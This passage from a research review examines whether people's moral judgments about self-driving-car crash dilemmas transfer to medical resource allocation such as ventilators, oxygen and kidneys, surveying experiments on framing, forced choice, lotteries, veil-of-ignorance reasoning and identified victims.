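The table shows how many people thought the helper should save the larger number. It counts only the first dilemma each person saw.

| | Oxygen | Fire engine |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect help that is on its way | 87% | 65% |
| Withdraw help that has begun | 53% | 64% |

The 22-percentage-point difference for redirection is far too large to be due to chance. The 11-point difference for withdrawal is not statistically reliable, although participants did rate withdrawing oxygen as less permissible than withdrawing the fire crew when asked separately.

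Kneer and Hannikainen attribute the higher support for redirecting oxygen to realism. In May 2020, shortages in intensive care were in the news every day, which they think made people engage differently with the oxygen dilemma than with the fire dilemma. The experiment cannot show how people's judgments change between a crash and a hospital, because both dilemmas are allocation decisions. In the fire dilemma, one engine is available for two fires and nobody has to steer a danger towards anyone, so by Foot's distinction it is about whom to aid, as the oxygen dilemma is.

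Whether help had already started made a difference of 34 points for oxygen but only one point for fire engines, which is a reason to be careful about transfer of any kind. A researcher who had studied only fires would have concluded that people see no difference between redirecting help and withdrawing it, and would have been badly wrong about hospitals. The effect depended on the setting even though these two cases are much more alike than a crash and a ventilator shortage.

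Some of Kneer and Hannikainen's own data also fit the realism explanation poorly. In their first study, in April 2020, they gave oxygen dilemmas to 906 people in nine states, some hit hard by the virus and some barely affected. They had expected that the dilemmas might feel more real where more people were ill, but local case rates made no difference to the answers. People who considered the virus a serious threat were slightly more willing to save the larger number, which fits the explanation a little better.

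The order of the dilemmas also mattered, as participants who judged the redirection of oxygen first were more willing to redirect the fire engine afterwards. This complicates any study of person-level transfer, because the same people have to be asked about both settings. If they try to be consistent, their first answer shapes their second, and the correlation between the two will be higher than if they had seen the cases months apart. Navajas and colleagues showed half of their participants the trolley case before the pandemic cases and the other half after. This balances any order effect across the sample but does not remove it.

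Kneer and Hannikainen also measured empathic concern, the tendency to feel for people in trouble. More empathic people were more likely to find it permissible to save the larger number in the oxygen dilemmas (r = 0.09) and less likely to find it permissible in traditional sacrificial dilemmas (r = −0.09). The difference between these correlations is statistically reliable, but each accounts for less than 1% of the variation. They also come from different participants. The oxygen figure comes from the first and third studies, and the other comes from the second, which used only traditional dilemmas. Empathic concern had no detectable correlation with judgments about what the agent should do in either kind of dilemma.

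The utilitarianism scale gave similar but slightly stronger results. Tolerance of instrumental harm predicted support for saving the larger number in both kinds of dilemma, though less strongly in the oxygen cases. Impartial beneficence predicted it only in the oxygen cases. Two people who both want to save five workers from a trolley may therefore disagree about oxygen, because one is mainly comfortable with harm and the other mainly wants everyone's life to count equally. If that is right, a person's trolley choices will only weakly predict their oxygen choices, even where the averages match.

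### Changing the illness and the equipment

Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, objected that Kneer and Hannikainen had not measured how realistic people found their two dilemmas, and that only one of them was medical. Their own experiments set every dilemma in a hospital. Participants imagined being the head of a hospital department in eastern France who could save five new patients only by taking oxygen or antibiotics from a patient in critical condition, who would then die. One version described an oxygen shortage caused by a new coronavirus, and the other described an antibiotic shortage caused by a bacterium in the town's water.

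The 140 people in the first experiment, questioned in January 2021, found the coronavirus version more realistic. On a six-point scale for whether it could happen, they gave it 5.30, against 4.40 for the antibiotic version. Their moral answers did not differ between the two versions. A second experiment with 320 students had the same result.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding, although Carron and colleagues present it as contrary. The higher support in Kneer and Hannikainen's study was for redirecting oxygen that had yet to arrive, but Carron and colleagues describe the participants as readier to disconnect oxygen than to call off a fire crew. Both French versions involve withdrawing treatment from a patient, and Kneer and Hannikainen had also found no reliable difference for withdrawal. The two hospital dilemmas also provide no evidence about accidents, and Carron and colleagues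 acknowledge that their medical setting may have hidden an effect of realism.

Confidence that the sacrifice would work did change the answers. Half of the students read a version that guaranteed the survival of the five and ruled out alternatives such as transferring patients or borrowing supplies. These students were more willing to take the oxygen or the antibiotics, by about 0.4 points on the six-point scale when their answers are combined. The outcomes in crash dilemmas are certain, unlike those a triage officer faces, so some of the support for saving the larger number in a crash could disappear in a hospital even if no one's principles changed.

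In Carron and colleagues' experiments, participants' answers also depended on which question they were asked. They were more willing to say they would take the oxygen than to say that taking it was appropriate (3.93 against 3.41 in the first experiment). Most studies of transfer change the question along with the case. Oftedal and colleagues, for example, asked what someone should do about the trolley, but asked whether the vaccine trial was justified.

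Moral judgments can depend even on which medical resource is scarce. Hristova and Grinberg (2023), in *Moral Judgments in COVID-19 Triage Dilemmas*, gave 91 people in Bulgaria the same pairs of patients and changed only whether a ventilator or an intensive care bed was scarce. The patient who arrived first always had a lower chance of recovery, fewer years to live or a poorer quality of life. At the end, participants rated the general principles from one to seven.

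| Principle | Ventilator | Bed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher chance of recovery | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Longer life expectancy | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Better quality of life | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| First come, first served | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Random choice | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Only the rating for first come, first served differed reliably between the ventilator and bed groups, and with fewer than 50 people in each, the difference was barely statistically significant. Hristova and Grinberg suspect that people see hospital beds as something one normally waits for, and apply the everyday rule of queueing to an emergency where it does not belong. The stakes do not explain the difference, because a patient who needs intensive care will die without the bed just as surely as without the ventilator. If changing the resource from a ventilator to a bed can lead people to rate first come, first served as highly as prognosis, changing the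 scenario to a car crash could shift their judgments considerably more.

Random choice ranked last for both resources, as it had in Hristova and Grinberg's earlier ventilator study, *Moral Judgments and Triage Principles related to COVID-19 Pandemic*. However, half of an American sample selected random choice for a hospital.

### Letting a machine draw lots

In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) studied whether people would let a machine leave a life-and-death decision to chance. Their third study is unusual in including both a driverless car and a medical algorithm. In the car case, an empty self-driving car gets into an accident through no fault of its own and must kill either one pedestrian or two. Of the 389 people who judged this case, 67.6% wanted the car to kill the one and 30.6% wanted it to pick at random, with equal odds.

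Another 372 people read about software that distributes medical resources between hospitals during the pandemic. Two patients in different hospitals need a specialist to put them on a ventilator, and only one specialist is free. One patient is 50 with a 75% chance of survival, and the other is 59 with an 85% chance. Here 51.1% wanted a random draw, 32.0% wanted to save the older patient with the better odds, and 16.9% wanted to save the younger one.

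The setting alone may not explain why people appear to want lotteries more in hospitals than on roads, because the two cases differ in other ways. The car case sets two lives against one, with nothing known about the pedestrians. The hospital case sets one life against one, with age favouring one patient and prognosis the other. The cases also differ in that the car kills someone, while the hospital software lets someone die.

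The two cases also differ greatly in how many lives a lottery would lose. If the car kills one pedestrian, two survive, while a random draw saves 1.5 on average, a loss of half a life. In the hospital, sending the specialist to the patient with better odds saves 0.85 lives on average, and a random draw saves 0.80. That loss is 0.05 lives, and the younger patient's extra years may make up for it. Lawlor's view that a fair chance can outweigh a small loss of life implies killing the one pedestrian and drawing lots between the patients. Someone who held it could give the majority answer in both cases without treating hospitals differently from roads.

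Bodenschatz and colleagues deliberately paired a case that had an obvious best outcome with one that did not, predicting that people would randomise more in the second. The result supports that prediction. To isolate the effect of the setting, they would have needed a medical case in which the software could send the specialist to either one patient or two, with no other difference between the patients.

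The study cannot measure transfer for this reason, but it does show that almost a third of people will choose a lottery over simply saving the clearly larger group when a crash dilemma includes that option. The Moral Machine website could not record that preference.

### Choices with real consequences

All the answers so far are to hypothetical cases. If people's answers to trolley cases don't predict what they do in a real situation built to resemble one, those answers are unlikely to predict what people do in a hospital.

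Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, presented students in Ghent with an apparently real dilemma. The students first answered ten hypothetical dilemmas online. A week or two later, each came to a laboratory where two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one, were wired to an electroshock machine. A timer gave the student 20 seconds to decide. If the student did nothing, the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock. Pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, as the students learned afterwards. Of the 192 students who went ahead with the experiment, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the scene, and 66% of them said they would press the button.

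Bostyn and colleagues reported that the students' hypothetical answers did not predict what they did with the real mice. Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data for real and imagined mice together and found that the answers did predict choices (p = 0.03). They found no reliable sign that the answers predicted real choices any worse than imagined ones. Bostyn and colleagues had failed to find a link among the students with real mice, which is weaker evidence than showing that the link was smaller for those students, and their experiment had not shown that. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) replied that their conclusion had never rested on prediction alone, because people had also been more willing to redirect a real shock than an imagined one.

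The next experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), used people and real shocks. Three confederates sat on chairs with electrodes attached, and two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. This first version had 438 participants, and a later one, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, reports on 794 across two studies. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict real choices. The link was moderate according to the later paper, but "only very modest" according to Bostyn in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, a magazine article about the work.

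Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third changed their decision, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. According to Bostyn, a participant's first choice did not predict the second. This is consistent with two-thirds repeating their choice, because if 80% of people redirect the shock each time and their two choices are unrelated, 32% will switch. Some participants said they had deliberately reversed their first choice. Others thought two people could bear a shock more easily because they had each other, and some did not want to be the one who decided.

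Sharing a burden over time is a familiar aim in resource allocation. A hospital that has turned the same group of patients away several times, for example, may owe them something at the next shortage. Crash dilemmas have no earlier round. The Moral Machine generates new characters for each scenario, so its visitors never decide again about someone they have already harmed. Experiments that repeat a decision affecting the same people can reveal a preference for sharing burdens over time, which isolated dilemmas cannot.

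Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested prediction over a much longer gap. He gave 15 new trolley dilemmas to 301 people who had answered six hypothetical ones four or five years earlier. The new dilemmas put money on the tracks instead of people. Each bag of money was another participant's one-dollar bonus, and pulling a lever could divert the trolley from, say, five bags to one. Dickinson later drew one scenario at random and carried out the decision. The old hypothetical answers predicted the new choices to a statistically significant degree. The sample was large enough to detect an effect that explains only about 2% of the variation, so significance alone does not show that the link is strong. But the link persisted over several years and despite the change from lives to dollars, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trolley answers are just noise.

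A trolley problem with money on the track is still a sacrificial dilemma, but an experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Carron and colleagues describe, moved closer to allocation. Participants decided whether to take meals away from one child at an orphanage in northern Uganda or from five, knowing that the researchers' donation would depend on their choice. More people acted to protect the five than said they would in an ordinary trolley case. Carron and colleagues rightly object that the victims and the harm had changed along with the stakes, since losing a meal is much less serious than being killed. The result may reflect the size of the harm more than the difference between real and imaginary choices.

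Bodenschatz and colleagues compared hypothetical and real stakes, holding everything else constant. German students had to cancel one person's earnings from a tedious task, cancel two people's, or let a computer draw lots. When the decision was hypothetical, 34.6% chose the draw, compared with 46% when it was real. Each group had only about 50 decision-makers, so a gap this size could easily arise by chance. If it is genuine, hypothetical surveys understate how much people want a lottery. In both groups, by far the fewest students chose to cancel two people's earnings.

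None of these experiments put participants in charge of a scarce treatment, but they roughly limit what we can expect crash dilemmas to predict about medical allocation. Hypothetical dilemmas have some power to predict real choices with the same structure, though apparently not much, and hospital decisions also have a different structure.

### Which sense of transfer each study tests

No study in the table tested whether people would accept a preference from crash dilemmas as a standing rule for hospitals. The two closest studies are by Navajas and colleagues, who asked about a committee's policy on ventilators, and by Hristova and Grinberg, who had people rate general principles. Neither study included a crash.

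| Study | What the researchers compared | Sense of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Oftedal and colleagues | Trolley cases and vaccine trials, same people | Person-level, for research trials instead of allocation |
| Navajas and colleagues | A trolley case and five pandemic cases, same people | Person-level, indirectly through a questionnaire |
| Kneer and Hannikainen | Oxygen and fire engines | Population-level, between two allocation decisions |
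| Carron and colleagues | Oxygen and antibiotics, different people | Population-level, within medicine |
| Hristova and Grinberg | Ventilators and beds, different people | Population-level, within medicine |
| Bodenschatz and colleagues | A car and a hospital algorithm, different people | Population-level, but with unmatched cases |
| Bostyn and colleagues, mice and later people | Hypothetical dilemmas and real shocks, same people | None of the three: hypothetical to real choices |
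| Dickinson | Hypothetical trolleys and real money, same people | None of the three: hypothetical to real choices |

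## What changes when the answer options and wording change

Visitors to the Moral Machine could only choose one party or the other, so their choices don't show whether they wanted cars to treat people differently or were just answering the question on the screen. Bigman and Gray (2020) examined this in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* by giving some people an additional answer option.

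### Adding "treat them equally"

Their main experiment had 2,352 participants, from two samples that roughly matched the American and British populations. Each person answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for every Moral Machine feature except species. About half had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also answer that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally.

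When asked to choose between men and women, 87.7% of those who had to pick one saved women, while 97.9% of those who could ask for equal treatment did so. With that option, about 80% wanted children and elderly people treated equally, and equality was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

The figures for women and men are consistent, because a person who thinks sex should make no difference must still choose when there are only two answers. The Moral Machine found only a weak preference for women, probably because its scenarios also differed in other ways that visitors could use to decide, such as which party was in the car's path. Bigman and Gray removed every difference except sex, and nearly nine in ten people then used it to decide. They seem to have treated sex as a tie-breaker, and few of them would have wanted it written into a car's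 software.

Both groups answered questions about programming, so the change from a single accident to a general rule does not explain the result. The extra answer made the difference, but this could be because of its wording, its meaning, or both. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that two of the answers contained the word "kill" and the one about equality did not. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe equal treatment just as accurately, and that fewer people would choose it.

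Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, they asked 843 Americans the same questions but reworded the equality answer to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Lawbreaking was the exception, with 53.1% wanting the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

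Awad and colleagues noted that, on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in this study. Some of that drop may be due to the participants, who came from a different online panel and were all American. Even if the wording caused the whole drop, majorities would still favor ignoring sex, fitness and status.

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One would consider only features of the situation, such as how many people it could save. The other would also consider personal features such as age, sex and status. The car that ignored personal features received 89.9% of the votes. This is limited evidence about age, because participants had to accept or reject all the personal features together. Someone who wanted cars to spare children, but not to favour executives over homeless people, would have had to vote against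 the car that considered age.

### The sliders

The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from people who could express indifference. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors who wanted the two treated equally could put it in the middle. Awad and colleagues reported the final positions for the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider.

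| Feature | Bigman and Gray's participants, with equality available | Moral Machine visitors' sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Most common answer: save more | Clearly favour more lives |
| Age | About 80% for equal treatment | Clearly favour the young |
| Obeying the law | Equality most common at first, but 53.1% favour the lawful after rewording | Clearly favour the lawful |
| Social status | Equality most common | Equality most common |
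| Fitness | Equality most common | Equality most common |
| Sex | Equality most common | Equality most common |

Status was the only feature on which visitors' slider settings clearly differed from their own earlier choices. In the dilemmas, they had tended to save people of high status. Awad and colleagues think those choices may reveal a bias that the visitors would not want anyone to act on. A doctor's decisions, or those of software trained on doctors' past decisions, could reflect the same kind of bias, which is a good reason to ask people directly about a feature before treating their choices as a policy.

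The sliders' starting positions may have biased the answers. Each slider began at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier answers, so someone who had mostly saved the young found the age slider already on that side. People tend to adjust too little from a starting point. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the visitors who had moved the slider in question and found the same pattern, though these visitors may still not have moved it far enough. Many visitors moved the status slider back to the middle, so the starting position cannot have determined everyone's answer.

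Whether people want cars to spare the young over the old remains in dispute. Most of the Moral Machine's visitors were young, and they had just judged 13 accidents, so they may have wanted to answer consistently. The response scales also differed. The slider let people express a mild preference for the young, while Bigman and Gray had them choose between a car that always kills the elderly to save children and one that ignores age. Many people with a mild preference for children could reasonably choose the car that ignores age.

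Together, the two teams' results are good evidence that people want machines to save more lives but not to rank people by sex, fitness or status. The forced choices had shown a preference on all four factors. Bigman and Gray also showed that a three-to-one majority for the young in single accidents does not establish that people want an age rule, although the slider results make it unlikely that the preference for the young comes purely from the forced-choice format.

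People who choose "treat equally" reject certain criteria without choosing what should replace them. A car that ignores age and sex still has to hit someone, and a hospital with one ventilator still has to give it to someone. The hospital could draw lots, follow the order of arrival or compare the patients' chances of survival. Each of these methods ignores sex and status, but in the ventilator survey by Awad, Bago and colleagues, people rated drawing lots far below following the order of arrival.

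### Choosing between patients of equal value

Awad and colleagues gave another argument for trusting the forced choices. A visitor who thought age should not count could have decided every case on other grounds, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero. The argument assumes that people who value two groups equally will ignore the difference between them when forced to choose.

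Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with medical projects in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*. Participants first did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing number to make two projects equally attractive. For example, if one project would treat 100 children, they wrote how many adults the other would have to treat. An answer of 100 means the participant values children and adults equally, and a higher answer means they value children more. Some participants filled in a survival rate instead of a number of patients. Later, the same people had to choose between the two projects they had made equally attractive.

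The researchers encouraged anyone who was indifferent between the projects to flip a coin or use a random number generator. If the matching had captured what people valued, they should all have been indifferent, and the group would have chosen each project about half the time.

When people chose between two groups that were equal in value by their own stated rates, they favored children, women, patients from their own country, and patients who were already ill over those who would fall ill in future. Of the Swedish students who had valued children more, 73.0% later chose the smaller number of children over the larger number of adults. In an American sample, 82.8% did. For example, most people who had just said that one child's life was worth exactly 1.5 adult lives would choose 100 children over 150 adults, which values a child's life at more than 1.5 adult lives. A hospital that wanted a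 rate of exchange between young and old lives would therefore get one rate by asking people to state it and another by asking them to choose between groups.

Psychologists call this pattern the prominence effect. Paul Slovic first reported it in 1975, in a study where people adjusted one baseball player's number of home runs until they judged him as valuable as another player. When they later had to choose between the two, they tended to pick the one with the better batting average. People give the more important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust them to be equally valuable, perhaps because that makes the choice easier to justify.

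The results for women and men can be set beside Bigman and Gray's:

| Setting | Saved women when they had to choose | Valued or treated both equally when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars, United States and Britain | 87.7% | 97.9% |
| Medical projects, Sweden | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Medical projects, United States | 82.1% | 94.9% |

On this feature, people gave much the same answers about cars and patients when the format was similar, and very different answers when it changed. A researcher who compared forced choices about cars with matched values for patients would wrongly conclude that people care about a person's sex on the road but not in medicine. Forced-choice surveys in both settings can also show a preference for saving women when hardly anyone in either setting wants that as a policy, so matching results are weak evidence that a preference would be acceptable as a rule.

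The results for age match less closely. Only 31.4% of the Swedes and 56.8% of the Americans valued children and adults exactly equally, well below the 80% who wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally. The medical setting may explain the difference, but so may the response scale. Like the sliders, the matching task picks up small preferences that a choice of three answers can hide, because respondents can write 110 instead of 100.

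Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that people mainly want to express views they can defend. Valuing women and men equally is the easiest position to defend. When a forced choice rules it out, people choose the next most defensible answer, which is to favour women. The researchers also raise the possibility that people start from the 100 on the page and adjust too little. Someone who slightly favours women might then still write 100, and the forced choice would reveal a small but genuine preference. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because a preference people invent to answer a question is a much worse guide to policy than one they already had.

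Matching is also a strange task because people express a preference by adjusting one option until they no longer prefer either. Some participants may have misunderstood it, even though the researchers excluded those who failed several checks. No one recorded which participants flipped a coin, either. But when the Americans had to choose between two identical projects, they split almost evenly, 46.9% to 53.1%. This suggests that they could be indifferent, yet they were not indifferent between 100 women and 100 men. That undermines the argument that Moral Machine visitors who valued everyone equally would have ignored age and sex.

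### Lives saved and lives lost

Wording can change answers to allocation questions even when the options stay the same. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group was given the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die, while the other offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

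Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose the value of saving x lives is √x and the value of losing them is −√x (a simplification that uses the stated probabilities unadjusted). Saving 200 for certain is worth √200, or about 14.1, while the gamble is worth ⅓ × √600, or about 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the certain programme is worth −√400, or −20, while the gamble is worth ⅔ × −√600, or about −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

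Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, reproduced the effect with five versions of the problem, and Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, reports that it has appeared in hundreds of studies. Changing the details of the task changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Some researchers doubt that the two descriptions are equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200 and does not mention the other 400.

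Kühberger also notes that participants in the original experiment, and in most of the later ones, could not say they were indifferent. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so anyone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either. In this respect the disease problem resembles a crash dilemma between parties of equal size: people have to choose even though they may have little reason to prefer either option, and something that perhaps should not matter can decide their answer.

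Crash dilemmas and ventilator questions are usually described differently, which complicates transfer. The Moral Machine shows who will die, while respondents to a ventilator survey typically choose who should receive the ventilator. The disease problem does not show how this difference affects age preferences, because it involves a choice between a certain option and a risky one, and the outcomes of a crash dilemma are all certain. It applies more directly to choices such as whether to give a scarce vaccine to a group it will certainly help a little or to gamble on using it to stop an outbreak.

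### Where the population ends

People also change how much they value equality when the boundaries of a population change. In *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001) studied preferences about screening tests for people on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Their earlier work had found that most people would rather give everyone a less effective test than give half of the population a more effective one at the same total cost. In the 2001 study, far fewer people preferred the less effective test when it could no longer reach everyone.

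In the 2001 experiments, the preference for wider coverage was again stronger when it meant covering the whole population than when it meant covering half. This pattern can be defended on principle, because the inequality disappears only when everyone gets the test. But whether a programme covers everyone depends on how the population is defined. A programme that covers all the enrollees in one state covers only some of the enrollees in two, so an official could make the same programme look universal or partial by changing which states count as the population.

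Colby, DeWitt and Chapman found in *Grouping Promotes Equality* that even a line down the middle of a screen can affect how people allocate resources. Participants had six kidneys for 12 patients, six with a high chance of a successful transplant and six with a low chance. Giving all the kidneys to the patients with a high chance would do the most good. When participants saw two labelled groups and assigned a number of kidneys to each, 40% gave all six to the high-chance patients. When each patient had an individual label and participants decided patient by patient, 75% did.

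Next, everyone decided patient by patient, and the researchers varied only the presentation. Some participants saw all 12 patients under the name of one merged hospital, and others saw them as two groups of six under separate hospital names. The researchers also showed names, ages and photographs to half of the participants. The percentages are for people who gave all six kidneys to the patients with the better chance:

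| | Two hospitals | One hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Names, ages and photographs | 31% | 39% |
| No identifying details | 73% | 87% |

Grouping made people spread the kidneys more evenly, and did so again in a preregistered study of about 1,000 people in which the group labels only repeated each patient's chance of success. In that study, participants who saw two groups were more likely to say they had considered things like race, sex or appearance (20% versus 13%). Colby and colleagues think these reasons were mostly rationalisations, because people also spread the kidneys when they had no such details to consider.

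The identifying details affected choices more than the grouping did. When the screen showed names, ages and photographs, fewer than half of the participants followed prognosis strictly. A crash dilemma consists almost entirely of details like these, whereas New York's triage officer sees organ scores. Some of the difference between crash answers and triage rules could therefore come from what the screen shows, which a hospital can control when it designs the software. Crash dilemmas also put people into two groups but never let respondents divide the benefit between them, so they cannot show whether respondents want to give each group something.

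There is little evidence on how often wording matters in allocation studies. *Validity, Reliability, and Framing Effects in Equity-Efficiency Trade-Off Studies*, by Chechulina, Chu and colleagues, reviewed 122 studies of how people trade equality against total health. Only 11 had tested for framing or similar effects. Six of those found nothing significant, which is a reason not to assume that every answer depends on framing.

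A more concrete scenario may make people less willing to give up health for equality. Some respondents in earlier surveys had "levelled down", choosing as if an extra year of life for the most privileged would make society worse off. Comerford et al. (2023), in *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health for health equality*, gave 495 British and American respondents either the usual abstract scenario or one in which COVID-19 had made rationing unavoidable. Fewer people levelled down in the pandemic scenario. Kneer and Hannikainen attribute the strong support for redirecting oxygen to the shortage feeling real, and that explanation would fit this result too.

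### One exercise for cars and ventilators

If answers depend this much on the format, a method of reasoning might transfer better than the answers themselves. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tried a method taken from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people would choose fair principles for society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it.

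*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes how the 2019 experiments worked. In the Footbridge case, participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people involved. Pushing the man would give them a 5/6 chance of surviving, and not pushing would give them 1/6. They said what they would want for their own sake, then judged the ordinary version of the case. They were more likely to approve of the push than people who had not done the exercise.

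In one of the experiments, a self-driving car could save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. Some of the 735 participants imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, which made them equally likely to be any of the ten people. The others imagined the reverse, which took the same arithmetic and the same effort to see other people's points of view, but did not give everyone equal weight. The first group was afterwards more willing to let the car sacrifice its passenger, which suggests that impartiality itself had an effect. The exercise also moved judgments about charity and healthcare towards the greater total benefit.

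The 2021 experiments applied veil-of-ignorance reasoning to a ventilator dilemma. A 65-year-old reaches the hospital just before a 25-year-old, only one ventilator is left, and whoever gets it will live to 80. Participants in the veil group imagined an even chance of being either patient. Under that assumption, giving the ventilator to the older patient would give them an average of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 more years of life, and giving it to the younger one would give them 0.5 × 55 = 27.5. All participants then said whether it was morally acceptable for the doctor to choose the younger patient.

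In the first study, 66% of the veil group said yes, compared with 53% of people who had skipped the exercise. In a replication with 1,256 people, the figures were 61% and 53%. The increase came entirely from participants over 30:

| Participant's age | Without the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Only 37 people aged 60 or over did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks, so the last figure could easily be off by 15 points. When Huang and colleagues included everyone who failed the checks, the figure fell to 55%, still well above the 33% without the exercise.

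Without the exercise, young and old people gave very different answers about ventilators, which suggests that self-interest affects those answers. It may affect answers about crashes too. An exercise that brings people's answers closer together would help a hospital that has to justify its rule to every age group.

These experiments are the best evidence so far that something carries over from cars to medicine. The same procedure moved judgments towards the greater total in both settings, even though the total was lives in the car case and years of life in the ventilator case. But different people judged the two cases, so the results don't show that a person's verdict on one predicts their verdict on the other. The ventilator experiments also compared the exercise with no exercise, so thinking about the numbers may account for part of the effect there. Huang and colleagues relied on the earlier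 experiments to rule this out as the whole explanation.

The exercise also favours a roughly utilitarian answer, because self-interested people with equal chances of being anyone will usually want whatever gives them the best outcome on average. Rawls did not let his choosers assume equal chances, and he concluded that they would protect whoever ended up worst off. A different version of the veil might therefore move people towards a different answer.

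Participants also could not choose a lottery. Tossing a coin for the ventilator would give someone behind the veil 17.5 further years on average, ten fewer than giving it to the younger patient, so a chooser who counted only expected years would reject the coin toss. But when Bodenschatz and colleagues asked people about two patients, about half wanted a random draw. They may be willing to give up some years of life for a fair chance, and a calculation of expected years does not include that preference.

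## Identified victims, statistical victims and general rules

When Colby and colleagues added names, ages and photographs to a transplant list, far fewer people allocated the kidneys strictly by prognosis. Some of those details, such as age, may have seemed relevant in themselves. People may also respond to the mere fact that a patient is a particular person. The identified-victim effect is a greater willingness to help identified people than an equal number of statistical victims, who will be harmed or saved but whose identities nobody knows when the decision is made. Small and Loewenstein's *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1968 that a particular person's death arouses guilt and awe, most of which disappears "when we deal with statistical death".

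The usual example of an identified victim is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. Donors sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein point out that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive care.

### Three contrasts in one example

Jessica's case differed in three ways from that of the children whom preventive care might have saved. Donors knew her name and face but could not know who the other children were, she was one child rather than many, and she was already in the well while the others were not yet ill. The examples in the table combine these contrasts differently.

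| | Named or unnamed | One or many | In danger now or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine characters | Unnamed, but drawn as types such as a girl or an executive | One to five in each party | Now |
| Patient on a ward | Named, and known to the staff | One | Now |
| Vaccine priority group | Unnamed | Often thousands | Later, and many would never fall ill |

A crash dilemma can reveal a preference only where its two parties differ. The Moral Machine varies the number of people in each party, but it identifies them all by type, not name, and both parties are about to be hit. It therefore cannot show whether people favour named victims over unnamed ones, or people in danger now over people who will be in danger later.

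The patient's place in the table depends on who is assessing them. The doctor at the bedside knows the patient as a person, while New York's triage officer sees organ scores. All the patients waiting for a ventilator are already in danger, so the third contrast gives no basis for choosing among them. It matters when a hospital is deciding whether to keep a ventilator free for someone who will probably arrive tomorrow, or when a government divides its budget between ventilators and vaccines.

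### Whether identification increases help

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, considered four possible reasons why people do more for identified victims than for statistical ones. Details make an identified victim more vivid. The victim's plight is certain, whereas a statistical victim only faces a risk. The decision to help an identified victim comes after the accident, when blame is easier to assign. And an identified victim is the entire group at risk, so a rescue saves 100% of it. In their two studies, the proportion of the at-risk group that could be saved mattered most, and the other explanations received little support. On this account, a disease that kills 100 people seems a calamity if they were a whole village, but not if they were spread across a country.

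Small and Loewenstein doubted that this was the full explanation. To test the effect of identification alone, they had to identify a person without revealing anything about them. In their laboratory experiment, each student received $10 in tokens, and half then lost theirs in a draw. Those who kept their money could give some to one of the students who had lost theirs, whom they picked by drawing a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned whose number it was. Students who drew first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew afterwards.

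A field experiment with 234 people in Pittsburgh had a similar result. Each person had just earned $5 for a survey and could donate any part of it towards a house for one of four needy families. People gave $2.93 on average when their letter said that the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 when it said that the charity had yet to choose. Both versions of the letter described all four families without revealing which one would get the house.

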